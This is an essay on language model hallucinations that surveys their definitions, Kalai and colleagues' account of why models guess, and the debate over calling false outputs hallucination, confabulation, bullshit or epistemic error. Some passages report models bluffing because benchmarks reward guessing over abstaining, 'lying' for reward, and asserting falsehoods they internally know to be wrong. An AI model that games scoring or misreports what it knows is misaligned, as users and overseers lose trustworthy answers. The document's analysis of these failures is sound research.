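# Language model hallucinations as epistemic errors, and what counts as understanding in a language model

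## What language models do, and what is called a hallucination

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly calculating which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A hallucination is output from a language model that reads as a statement of fact but is false or unsupported, such as an invented court case or a wrong date of birth. Hallucinations are usually fluent, and they look the same as correct answers. Engineers treat hallucination as a defect to reduce. Philosophers disagree about what sort of defect it is, and this disagreement is connected to another about whether a machine that works on text can understand anything.

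The strongest models still hallucinate, though more on some tasks than others. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that places models in artificial worlds where every fact is recorded, compared a dozen frontier and open models. The frontier models made almost no mistakes about things directly in view, but they still made mistakes about things they had observed earlier and about the results of an action.

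### How a language model produces text

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with three numbers. The model uses the sequence of numbers to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "To be or not to", most of the probability may fall on "be". The program picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation on the longer sequence, and it can produce a whole essay this way.

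The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. In pretraining, developers run the model over a huge amount of text, often trillions of words from websites, books and articles. At each position, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the resulting "base model" as highly capable but hardly useful, because it continues text plausibly but cannot reliably follow instructions. Given a question about someone's birthday, it might continue with a second question, as in a quiz.

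Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on prompts paired with good responses, then adjust it towards the kinds of response human raters prefer. Many recent models also learn to produce intermediate "reasoning" text before they answer, which improves their results on logic problems.

Both stages store what the model learns about the world across its weights, not in a list of facts that anyone could consult. Retrieval adds an outside source. A search program finds documents relevant to the question and adds their text to the prompt, which the model then continues without any change to its weights. The answer can still conflict with the retrieved text. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a question about the capital of Freedonia. According to the retrieved page, Freedonia is a fictional country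 from a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital, but the model's answer gives Freedstadt as the capital and two million as the population.

### From sharpened faces to false statements

Histories of the word usually start in computer vision, where hallucinating was useful. Baker and Kanade (2000), in *Hallucinating Faces*, enlarged small pictures of faces, some only 12 by 16 pixels, to 96 by 128. The program added detail that the small pictures did not contain, using what it had learned about other faces, and Baker and Kanade described the added pixels as "in effect, hallucinated". The method worked only on faces. With a set of other pictures, mostly outdoor scenes, the program did worse than ordinary interpolation.

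An older use of the term, however, is a complaint about how programs handle text. Pearson (2024), in *Why "Hallucination"?*, traces it to a 1982 Cambridge thesis, Tait's *Automatic summarising of English texts*. Tait was discussing FRUMP, an early text-parsing program that could match an article to an expected story regardless of what the article said. Tait called this "the hallucination of matches" and objected above all that the program gave no warning. Tait thought that a system that could not process a text would do better to give no analysis and indicate that it had failed.

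The negative sense spread in the 2010s. In 2015 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described models hallucinating plausible web addresses and mathematical proofs. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) applied the word to captions that mention objects not in the picture. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) used it for translations "completely untethered from the source material". Researchers working on automatic summaries adopted it next. As models grew more capable and people asked them questions without providing a source document, "hallucination" came to cover fluent falsehoods in general.

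### Intrinsic, extrinsic and true hallucinations

The work on translation and summaries produced a definition of hallucination based on faithfulness to a source rather than truth about the world. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines hallucination as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source provided, and distinguishes two types. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021. An extrinsic hallucination can be neither confirmed nor refuted from the source. In the survey's example, a summary adds that China has already started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, but the article mentions trials without mentioning China.

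That addition could well be true and would still be a hallucination on this definition. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. A BBC article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, without giving the year of the election. One model's summary added the year, 2016. The year was right, but it counts as an extrinsic hallucination because it is not in the article. The reference summary, written by a journalist, also gives the year and so contains the same hallucination.

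How often unsupported statements are true depends on the system. For Maynez and colleagues, trained annotators checked one-sentence summaries of 500 articles. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were false. A year later, Cao, Dong and Cheung reported in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) that much hallucinated content is factual. This is partly consistent with the earlier study, in which pretrained models, which have more background knowledge to draw on, had the highest share of factual additions.

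Other definitions count even true statements as hallucinations. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark for summaries, counts "water is odorless" as a hallucination if the passage being summarized states that water has a smell. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's mathematical framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. Under that definition, a correct report of this morning's weather would be a hallucination.

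Liu and colleagues try to bring these uses under one scheme. They argue that every definition assumes a reference world for checking claims, a limit on what the model can observe, and a policy for settling conflicts between sources. Suppose a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives. A model that replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address is hallucinating if the prompt is the reference, but not if the real world is. The scheme clarifies a good deal, but it does not cover the older definitions as completely as Liu and colleagues suggest. In their formal version, an output counts as a hallucination only if at least one of its claims is false in the reference world, and a claim that the reference neither supports nor contradicts counts as "unknown". With the article as reference, the sentence about China would therefore not be a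 hallucination.

Whether hallucinations count as epistemic errors depends a great deal on the definition of hallucination. A model that adds a true date to a summary has departed from its instructions, but it may have shown good knowledge. An answer that is false, or true only by luck, raises the epistemic question much more directly.

### The birthday example

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for the day and month of Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn. The hallucination is extrinsic because nothing in the question confirms or refutes any date.

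Their explanation begins with pretraining. A birthday is an arbitrary fact, in the sense that no pattern in other people's birthdays helps to work it out. Kalai and colleagues connect the production of such facts with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones. Any base model can serve as a sorter: a statement passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. The test for the sorter is a mixture, half valid statements and half randomly chosen errors. They then prove that

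$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err is the rate at which the model generates errors, and err<sub>iiv</sub> is the rate at which it misclassifies statements as valid or erroneous (the letters stand for "is it valid"). |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so the fraction is tiny, and Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining. A model that cannot tell the right date from the wrong ones must therefore generate wrong ones often. The result holds even if the training text contains no errors. It also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% of them appear exactly once in the training text.

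A base model could in principle learn during post-training to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers train towards discourage this, because most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under that scoring, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Vempala (2025), in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposes keeping the point for a correct answer, giving zero for expressed uncertainty and giving errors a negative score. If a wrong answer lost a full point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the guess was more likely to be right than wrong.

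This explains why models produce wrong dates, but not how to describe what has gone wrong when they do. Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student who bluffs in an exam. But a bluffing student has some idea of what he doesn't know, and no theorem about error rates can establish that a model does.

### Knowledge, warrant and understanding

Epistemology is the philosophical study of knowledge and related achievements. Beisbart (2026) points out in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that the field's central terms are normative, because calling a belief justified has consequences for what someone ought to believe.

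A belief is a state of taking something to be true. Justification means having good grounds for a belief, as a registrar has for a belief about someone's date of birth after just reading the birth certificate. Warrant is whatever makes a statement well supported and not merely true by luck, and one can ask whether a statement has it without first settling what the speaker believes. If DeepSeek-V3 had given the right date on a fourth attempt, in the same way as it reached the other three, the answer would have been true but unwarranted.

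A process is reliable if it mostly yields truths across the cases in which people use it. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A model can be well calibrated and still very unreliable. For example, a program that gave each day of the year a 1/365 probability of being someone's birthday would be well calibrated, but it would nearly always be wrong if it had to name the day.

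The traditional analysis defines knowledge as justified true belief. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026) apply this definition to language models in *The Epistemological AI Turn* and find that the models lack both belief and justification. Other definitions may lead to a different conclusion, so Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) review several standard ones in *Defining Knowledge* and work out how each would apply to a language model.

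Knowing a fact is also different from understanding a subject. A child can know a birthday by rote. Understanding genetics means grasping how its facts depend on one another, well enough to explain some of them by others and to handle a case the textbook leaves out. Understanding can't supply Kalai's birthday, so a wrong date is primarily a gap in knowledge. In another test in the same paper, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word was in the prompt and contains only one. This mistake looks more damaging, because a person who made it would seem not to understand spelling or counting. But a model receives tokens rather than letters, so even here we need an argument to infer a lack of understanding from a wrong answer.

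### Where the two disputes meet

One dispute is about what kind of failure a hallucination is. A wrong birthday might be something like a misperception, as the word "hallucination" suggests. It might be a confabulation, which in psychology is a false account given without intent to deceive, often to fill a gap in memory. It might be bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech produced without regard for whether it is true. Or it might be an epistemic error, which is a failure to meet the standards for knowledge, such as evidence, reliability or knowing when to withhold judgment.

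The other dispute is over whether language models understand any of the text they produce, and by what criteria anyone could tell. Knowing how the models work does not quickly settle it. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to argue that models can do nothing but predict tokens because that is how they learn. The argument leaves out post-training, and it wrongly treats a system's training objective as a complete description of what the system does.

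The dispute over whether hallucinations are epistemic errors is connected to the dispute over what counts as understanding, because an epistemic error seems to require something that can be right or wrong about the world. Suppose someone throws dice to choose a date and reads out "3 July" as Kalai's birthday. The sentence is false, but the dice made no mistake about Kalai. If a language model is like the dice, a hallucination is just a false sentence, and any epistemic error is made by the people who trust it. But if the model has internal states about Kalai, those states could be wrong.

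Whether a state is in error depends on what we take it to represent. Millière and Buckner give the example of a neural state in a frog that responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If the state represents whatever triggers it, it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. Responding to a bee is a mistake only if the state's function is to detect flies. A state's function might come from evolution or, in a language model, from training. *Language Without Propositions* (2026) attributes hallucinations to the lack of anything in a model that could represent a proposition as true or false. If that is right, calling a hallucination an "epistemic error" assumes a capacity that the model doesn't have.

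A thermometer that reads five degrees too high is in error by the standard of its job, without understanding temperature. When a language model gives a wrong birthday, people who call this an epistemic error usually mean more than that kind of instrument fault. They mean that the model lacked grounds for the date and should have abstained.

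## Hallucination, confabulation and bullshit as rival descriptions

Calling a language model's false output "hallucination", "confabulation" or "bullshit" compares the model to a person who is failing in a particular way. DeepSeek-V3's three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday somewhat resemble all three kinds of failure. The choice of word affects whether a false output counts as an epistemic error, because someone who misperceives or misremembers is trying to get something right, while a bullshitter is not.

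### Hallucination as false perception

In psychology, a hallucination is a perceptual experience not caused by any outside stimulus, such as hearing a voice in an empty room. In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) review the research and report that hallucinations can occur in any sense, though most known cases involve sight or hearing. Schizophrenia, Parkinson's disease and Alzheimer's disease can cause hallucinations, but healthy people also have them, for example after a bereavement.

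Comparing language models' errors to hallucinations makes some sense because a hallucination can seem just like a real perception. Someone who hallucinates a voice may be unable to tell from the sound that nobody is there, and someone who reads an invented court case can't tell from the wording that no court decided it. The comparison fits image-captioning programs best, because they at least receive a picture. But a human hallucination misleads the person who has it, while a chatbot's misleads the reader.

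Critics of the word "hallucination" mainly object that language models have no senses. Hallucinations are false perceptions, and *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) argues that the word misrepresents how generative models work because they perceive nothing. Pantsar and Fabry add that hallucinations are conscious experiences, and that there is no evidence that chatbots have any. They also point out that producing a sentence is a kind of action, so a chatbot's false sentence would not be a false perception even if the chatbot could perceive.

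The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater prefer the word "bullshit". In *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* (Scientific American, 2024), they contrast chatbots with Shakespeare's Macbeth, who sees a dagger floating in the air. Macbeth's eyesight is normally reliable and connected to the world, so the dagger is a breakdown in something that usually works. A chatbot produces its false sentences by the same process as its true ones. They conclude that a chatbot never tries to represent the world, even when it gets things right. But a single process can represent something correctly at some times and incorrectly at others, as a thermometer does. Whether a model represents anything depends on what goes on inside it, and the article supports its answer only with a general account of token prediction.

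Many researchers who use the word would accept most of this criticism. Kalai and colleagues note that the error differs fundamentally from human perceptual experience, but still use "hallucination" as a technical term for plausible falsehoods. OpenAI also kept the word in its GPT-4 technical report, while acknowledging in a footnote that it could mislead people about how the model learns. Technical terms often lose their original meaning, as "virus" did in computing.

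Pantsar and Fabry reply that people don't always recognise a metaphor. Most people know that a thermostat has no desires, but they may be less sure about a chatbot that apologises when they correct it. Metaphors also influence what researchers look for. People who propose rival metaphors criticise one another's choices as misleading, so they can hardly claim that the choice makes no difference.

The defence works for researchers who state a definition and keep to it, but it gives up the comparison with perception. If "hallucination" just means a false or unsupported output, someone could use the word and still think the failure was a confabulation, bullshit or an epistemic error.

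### Confabulation as gap-filling

Clinicians use "confabulation" for false or badly supported accounts that people give in good faith. In Anton's syndrome, for example, people who have lost their sight insist that they can see. Pantsar and Fabry quote a working definition from Lisa Bortolotti and Rochelle Cox, in which the speaker believes the story and may maintain it despite counterarguments. Confabulation isn't always a sign of illness, since young children do it, and so do ordinary adults in experiments on decision-making.

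The journalist Benj Edwards argued for the word "confabulation" in the technology magazine *Ars Technica* in 2023. He accepted that ChatGPT does not work like a brain but saw "a creative gap-filling principle at work" in both. When the training data lacks some information, the model fills the gap with plausible words, without intending to deceive. Smith, Greaves and Panch, who work in psychiatry and public health, argue in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (2023) that a more careful choice of metaphor could also suggest new directions for research.

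The dates given for Kalai's birthday fit the description of confabulation well. Each was plausible, and nothing indicated an intention to mislead. People also confabulate when they speak, so the objection that writing isn't perceiving doesn't apply to this term.

The likeness is weaker for memory and belief. In what philosophers call mnemonic confabulation, someone seems to remember an event that has no connection to anything in their past. Pantsar and Fabry argue that a chatbot can't do this, because it has no personal past to remember. People also confabulate to make sense of themselves and their experiences, but there is no evidence that chatbots do. Hicks, Humphries and Slater object that the word "confabulation" suggests something exceptional happens when an output is false, as if the model normally consulted its memory and filled gaps only in these cases.

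A defender can answer some of these points. Bortolotti and Cox's definition covers any badly supported statement that the speaker believes, not only statements about the speaker's own life. The complaint about exceptional cases would also be weaker if people produced true recollections by the same process as false ones. The more serious difficulty is that confabulation requires belief. A patient who confabulates is sincere, which is why we don't call it lying or bluffing. If DeepSeek-V3 had no belief about Kalai's birthday, its answer was not sincere, even though it was not meant to deceive.

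Computer scientists have given "confabulation" technical meanings that do not mention belief. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) uses the word only for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, a number that affects which token the program picks. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may correctly answer KRAS G12C on one run and incorrectly answer KRAS G12D on the next. The definition excludes misconceptions that the model has learned from its training data and repeats every time. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word in much the same way.

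*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) almost reverses this meaning. It defines a confabulation as an error that persists however the user phrases the question, and calls an error that comes and goes with the phrasing a "semantic illusion". *ReFACT* (2025), a benchmark of scientific errors, uses "confabulation" for fluent, plausible text with a subtle mistake in it, such as the claim that mitochondria produce glucose. So some researchers would call a learned misconception a confabulation, while others use it as the standard example of an error that isn't one. This weakens one reason for preferring the word, which was that it seemed more exact than "hallucination".

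### Frankfurt's bullshitter

Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, which appeared in 1986 and again as a short book in 2005, explains bullshit by contrasting it with lying. Liars need a view about what is true because they want to lead people away from it. Bullshitters choose their words for some other effect, such as impressing or persuading people, and can do that without a view about what is true. Both pretend to be trying to communicate the truth, but the liar hides an attempt to make us believe something false, while the bullshitter hides a lack of interest in whether the statement is true.

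Fisher (2024) gives the example of a visiting politician who tells a crowd that the people make their town wonderful. The politician neither knows nor cares whether this is true, and doesn't mind whether the crowd believes it, as long as they think the remark is sincere. The remark could be true, since bullshit need not be false. Frankfurt nevertheless called bullshit "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are", because a liar at least pays attention to the truth.

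Several writers applied the idea to ChatGPT soon after its release, and Hicks, Humphries and Slater developed it most fully in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. In hard bullshit, the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about their agenda, as when a student who hasn't done the reading tries to sound well informed. Soft bullshit lacks that intention.

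Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth, and so produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. If it has some, they should reflect its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing, humanlike text rather than accurate text. Hicks, Humphries and Slater concede that a rock has no intention to convey truths either, and that it would be absurd to call a rock a bullshitter. But ChatGPT, they say, differs from a rock because it produces text that looks like someone making claims.

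Their argument for hard bullshit is more tentative. It uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. From that stance, ChatGPT is trying to pass as an ordinary conversational partner, and so it misleads people about what it is doing. Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu look for the intention in people instead, suggesting in Undark (2023) that an algorithm bullshits when its creators design it to impress users without concern for truth. On their view, ChatGPT was working as designed when it gave the population of Mars as 2.5 billion.

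This account applies to correct answers as well. If bullshit depends on how a speaker relates to the truth, and the model's relation to the truth is always the same, then "Paris is the capital of France" is also bullshit when ChatGPT produces it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater accept this and see it as an advantage over "hallucination" and "confabulation", which suggest that the model is doing something different when it goes wrong. Users therefore can't conclude from a run of correct answers that the program is designed to produce true ones.

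### Whether indifference needs a mind

In *Output first*, a talk to the Australasian Association of Philosophy, Wyatt (2026) sets out a 2025 response by Gunkel and Coghlan. One of their objections is that human bullshitters could care about the truth of what they say but don't, whereas it is highly contentious whether a language model could care about anything. We criticise a bullshitting politician for failing to care. If a model can't care, its "indifference" is just an absence, and the comparison attributes a human attitude to it, which is the same fault critics have found with "hallucination". According to *Hallucinating with AI*, Gunkel and Coghlan don't object to metaphors as such, but they find "hallucinate" and "confabulation" more apt than Frankfurt's bullshit.

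Pantsar and Fabry make the same objection to both kinds of bullshit. The definition of soft bullshit mentions the speaker's agenda, and they argue that ChatGPT has none. They object that the argument for hard bullshit shifts from having intentions to being describable as if one had them. They argue that appealing to the designers' intentions doesn't help either, because the chatbot's mistakes are what need explaining, and there is no evidence that OpenAI set out to deceive people about what ChatGPT is for.

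Hicks, Humphries and Slater can reply that, on their reading, Frankfurt's indifference requires only a lack of concern with truth. Fisher grants this for the sake of argument but raises a further problem. Speakers ordinarily count as saying something only if they have the right intentions. Wind in the trees can make a "shhh" sound, and pebbles on a beach can happen to spell "hi", but neither has said anything. If a language model has no intentions, it may not be saying anything whose truth it could be indifferent to.

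Fisher redefines bullshitting so that it needs neither a speaker nor an attitude. On this definition, a system bullshits if it responds to a request for facts with a sentence that can be true or false, without first assessing whether it is true. Wind and pebbles don't qualify, because nobody asked them anything or designed them to answer. A language model can qualify, but it doesn't have to, because a developer could add a step that checks the content.

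Fisher describes asking ChatGPT about the time the former British prime minister John Major fell into a pond. In October 2023 it gave a detailed story in which Major climbed out soaked and smiling in front of photographers. In November it replied to the same prompt that there was no record of such an incident. It seemed to Fisher that ChatGPT had begun to check its possible outputs. One prompt on two occasions can't establish that, and the model might instead have learned to produce cautious replies to odd questions about politicians. But the new definition turns a puzzle about attitudes into a question about mechanism that researchers can investigate, namely whether a model assesses its answers.

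The example also shows a weakness in the argument from design. Gunkel and Coghlan point out that developers fine-tune some models for correctness, and that these models appear to track truth. The claim that ChatGPT's designers aim only at convincing text therefore describes pretraining better than the finished product. The claim also comes close to Millière and Buckner's redescription fallacy.

### Judging the output instead

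Wyatt takes up another suggestion from Gunkel and Coghlan, that bullshit is a property of the words themselves and not of the state of whoever produced them. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on a theory of truth and gets five titles that don't exist. We would naturally call the list bullshit. Now suppose the same person uploads a draft paper to Claude, asks for a tough referee's report, and gets one that identifies real flaws in the argument. Few people would call that report bullshit, but Hicks, Humphries and Slater's account commits them to calling it that.

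Wyatt builds on an account by the philosopher Florian Cova, who describes a waiter in a pompous French restaurant. A customer who speaks little French asks what a dish is, and the waiter calls it the Prince of the Seas in a sauce of the fruits of Provence. The dish is sardines in oil. The name tracks the truth, since an experienced diner could work out the ingredients from it. Cova concludes that someone can bullshit while respecting the truth, and that the essential feature of bullshit is that it seems more valuable than it is.

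Wyatt simplifies this into a definition on which an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it furthers none of that inquiry's aims. An entity is bullshitting when it carries out a process that yields bullshit more often than not. On these definitions, language models sometimes produce bullshit and are bullshitters only in a rather weak sense. *Measuring Bullshit in the Language Games played by ChatGPT* (Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues, 2024) also works from the text, using statistical analysis of its language.

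Wyatt's definition avoids speculation about machine minds and matches how people ordinarily complain about chatbots. But as a description of what has gone wrong, it covers both too much and too little. A careful biographer who copies a birthday from a misprinted official register has done everything properly, yet the wrong date counts as bullshit because it doesn't help a reader find the right one. A lucky right date from DeepSeek-V3 would have answered Kalai's question, so it probably wouldn't count as bullshit. Wyatt does list insufficient evidence among the features that make an assertion more likely to be bullshit, but a lucky guess can lack evidence and still help. Judging outputs by their usefulness leaves out warrant, which the biographer has and the guesser lacks.

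### Proposals to drop or replace the words

Pantsar and Fabry reject all three metaphors. They start from George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's theory that a metaphor helps us understand one domain by mapping items from a more familiar domain onto it. A metaphor can fail because the two domains are too dissimilar, because no workable mapping exists, or because the supposedly familiar domain is unclear. "Life is hell" has the last problem, since people understand life better than they understand hell. Pantsar and Fabry find that psychologists disagree about how to define both hallucination and confabulation, and that chatbots are too unlike the people who hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit. The abstract of the version published in *Synthese* in 2026 names only hallucinating and bullshitting as the popular metaphors.

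Pantsar and Fabry's standard for similarity seems too strict. One of their examples of a successful metaphor is the mind as a machine, which lets people say "I'm a little rusty today". Minds and machines differ in kind, but the phrase works because it picks out one way in which they are alike. Confabulation could work in the same way if a model's errors clustered where it lacked information. They show that each metaphor has misleading associations, but whether it also captures a useful likeness depends on facts about the models, not on definitions of the human conditions.

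Pantsar and Fabry suggest replacing metaphors with plain words such as "factually incorrect", "inaccurate" and "wrong". These words are clear, but they do not distinguish a date the model invented from one it copied accurately from a mistaken source. They also do not cover unsupported statements that happen to be true.

Others want a new technical term. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* cites a study of researchers' views in which about 40% preferred "fabrication", although the paper keeps "hallucination" as the general label. The United Nations University proposes "data-driven fabrication", "model confabulation" or "factual inconsistency", partly because "hallucination" makes a predictable fault of the technology look like an unfortunate quirk and so reduces pressure on the companies. But in ordinary use, "fabrication" suggests that someone knowingly made the thing up.

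The most thorough proposals would change much more than the word "hallucination". Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, deny that AI systems "make up" facts, make "mistakes" or even answer questions. They argue that such language hides the limitations of what they call probabilistic automation systems. They have since proposed replacing "hallucination" with "undesirable output". Glessmer (2026), who writes about university teaching, discusses *De-anthropomorphizing "AI"*, a related paper that Inie and Bender wrote with P. Zukerman, and plans to say "AI products" instead of "AI tools". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers make themselves the subject of the sentence. They would write that they observed ChatGPT's outputs reaching a human-level score, not that ChatGPT performs at a human level.

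"Undesirable output" lets the people who use or build the system set the standard, as Bender and Inie think they should. But an insult or a set of instructions for making a weapon is undesirable too, even if every word is accurate, and some users welcome a flattering falsehood. The term therefore loses the connection with truth that made the phenomenon worth naming. Bender and Inie's ban on "mistake" also assumes an answer to the question in dispute. If a model has internal states that can be right or wrong about the world, "mistake" may be literally correct.

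Much of the case for renaming depends on the idea that words change how people treat the technology. Hicks, Humphries and Slater mention drivers lulled into a false sense of security by the phrase "self-driving", and a Google employee who came to believe that a chatbot was sentient. Both examples show people misjudging machines, and the first may well involve a misleading name, but neither shows that the word "hallucination" leads people to misjudge language models.

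### What the descriptions predict

The three comparisons are more useful as hypotheses about behaviour than as labels, because they lead us to expect different patterns of error.

If false outputs resembled misperceptions, they would be lapses in a process that normally gives the model accurate information about the world. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that this comparison also suggests a remedy, connecting the model to better sources, but they report that linking ChatGPT to search engines and mathematical software had only limited success. That evidence is from 2023, and it is doubtful that the comparison implies the remedy. Human hallucinations occur without a stimulus, so a clearer view of the surroundings might not stop them.

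If a model's errors are confabulations, they should occur where its information is missing or out of reach, and its answers should be good elsewhere. If nothing in the model determines the answer, asking repeatedly should produce different answers, as it did with Kalai's birthday. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses this variation to detect one class of errors. Variation alone wouldn't justify the comparison with clinical confabulation, because repeated dice rolls vary too. A closer resemblance to the patient would require something in the model that treats the invented answer as true.

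The bullshit account predicts that how a model answers will reveal little about whether the answer is right. Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, illustrates this with a friend who claims to have slept for three hours. You can infer that they slept longer if you know they always exaggerate their insomnia, but you can infer nothing if they have no idea how long they slept and picked three because it sounded low. Landes adds that language models state false things as confidently as true ones. Researchers can test this claim by comparing confidence with accuracy.

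High accuracy alone would not refute the bullshit account. Hicks, Humphries and Slater accept that true sentences are often the most likely continuations, so a model could be right most of the time without any concern for truth. Stronger evidence would show that the model internally distinguishes what it has good information about from what merely sounds plausible, and that this distinction affects what it asserts. The distinction alone would not be enough, because Frankfurt's bullshitters may know that they don't know what they are talking about and carry on anyway. If a model had a reliable internal signal of its own ignorance but the signal did not affect its answers, it would be more like Frankfurt's bullshitters than a model with no such signal.

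One model may also fail in several ways. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* distinguishes arbitrary answers from learned misconceptions, failures of reasoning, and cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward. A model that repeats a popular myth because its training text was full of it is more like an honest person with bad sources than a confabulator or a bullshitter.

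## The case for calling hallucinations epistemic errors

A model that repeats a myth from its training text and a model that invents a birthday both give false answers, but only the second has no basis for its answer. People who call hallucinations epistemic errors want to capture that difference without deciding whether the model is more like a patient who hallucinates or a person who bluffs. They compare the model's output with what it had grounds to say. But "epistemic error" can mean at least four things, and an output that is an error in one sense may not be one in another.

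### Four meanings of the term

In the most demanding sense, an epistemic error is a false belief. DeepSeek-V3 would have made this kind of error if it believed that Kalai was born on 3 July, as a person might after misreading a birth certificate. Language models can only make such errors if they have beliefs, and *Language Without Propositions* gives a reason to doubt that they do.

An error can also lie in an unreliable process. A way of answering questions is faulty if it produces too few true answers, regardless of what, if anything, the system believes. We already judge instruments by this standard.

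A hallucination may also be an epistemic error because it asserts more than the evidence supports. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, gives the example of a chatbot that tells a customer when a package should arrive, although it has no access to shipping records. DeVilling holds that we can assess this answer without attributing mental states to the model, because the answer works as a claim to know something and we can check whether the system had the evidence for it. A well-calibrated model can still fail this test. Suppose a model gives 50 answers, each with 70% internal confidence, and 35 are right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it overclaims in all 50 answers if it words them as plain statements of fact.

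Finally, the error might be a failure to abstain. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) judges a response by whether it was appropriate given the information available, not by correctness alone. In one type of question, the model receives a document and is asked for a value that is missing from it. The right response is to say so. A model that fails to abstain often overclaims too, but it can avoid overclaiming without abstaining, for example by giving a date and saying that it is only a guess.

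### Four test cases

The four meanings give different verdicts on the following cases.

| Case | False belief | Unreliable process | Assertion beyond the evidence | Failure to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lucky correct birthday | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A falsehood copied faithfully from bad training data | Yes, if models have beliefs | Depends on how we describe the process | Not if the source seemed sound | Not if the source seemed sound |
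| Fiction that the user asked for | No | Only if we count sentences not offered as fact | No | No |
| A false statement while the model internally registers the truth | No | Yes, in the reporting | Yes | No, because it should have given the true answer |

If DeepSeek-V3 gave a fourth answer that was correct by luck, the answer would involve no false belief, but it would still be unwarranted. If the first three answers were errors because of how the model arrived at them, the fourth would be an error too.

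A model's answer can also be false but have some warrant, which is the reverse of a true answer that lacks it. Suppose a reference book misprints a date, other texts repeat the misprint, and a model trained on them gives that date every time. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) describes models as transmitting information that other people have already reasoned out, so their epistemic performance is only as good as their data. On that description, the model has transmitted the date properly and the mistake is in the book. The false date therefore has some warrant, though how much depends on the source. A careful reader would discount a falsehood from a joke website, and the same paper argues that models cannot evaluate evidence in this way.

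Requested fiction is the easiest case. If a user asks for a story in which Kalai blows out the candles in July, the sentence about July is false, but the model has not presented it as fact. The unreliable-process reading must count only output that is presented as fact, because otherwise a program that wrote excellent novels would be classed as an unreliable source of information.

In the last case, something inside the model carries the right date and could be used to answer the question, but the output gives a different date, perhaps because the user suggested it. Finding out whether this happens requires experiments on models' internal states. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* proposes a sign that anyone can observe from outside: if the model answers correctly when the user rewords the question without changing its meaning, the knowledge was accessible without retraining or extra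 information. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) describe a similar case in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*. A model asked to explain how Galileo's lessons influenced Aristotle's philosophy may write a fluent account, even though Aristotle died nearly 1,900 years before Galileo was born. The same model often gives the right dates when asked directly when each of them lived. Ackermann and Emanuilov add that current frontier models are less likely to make this particular mistake.

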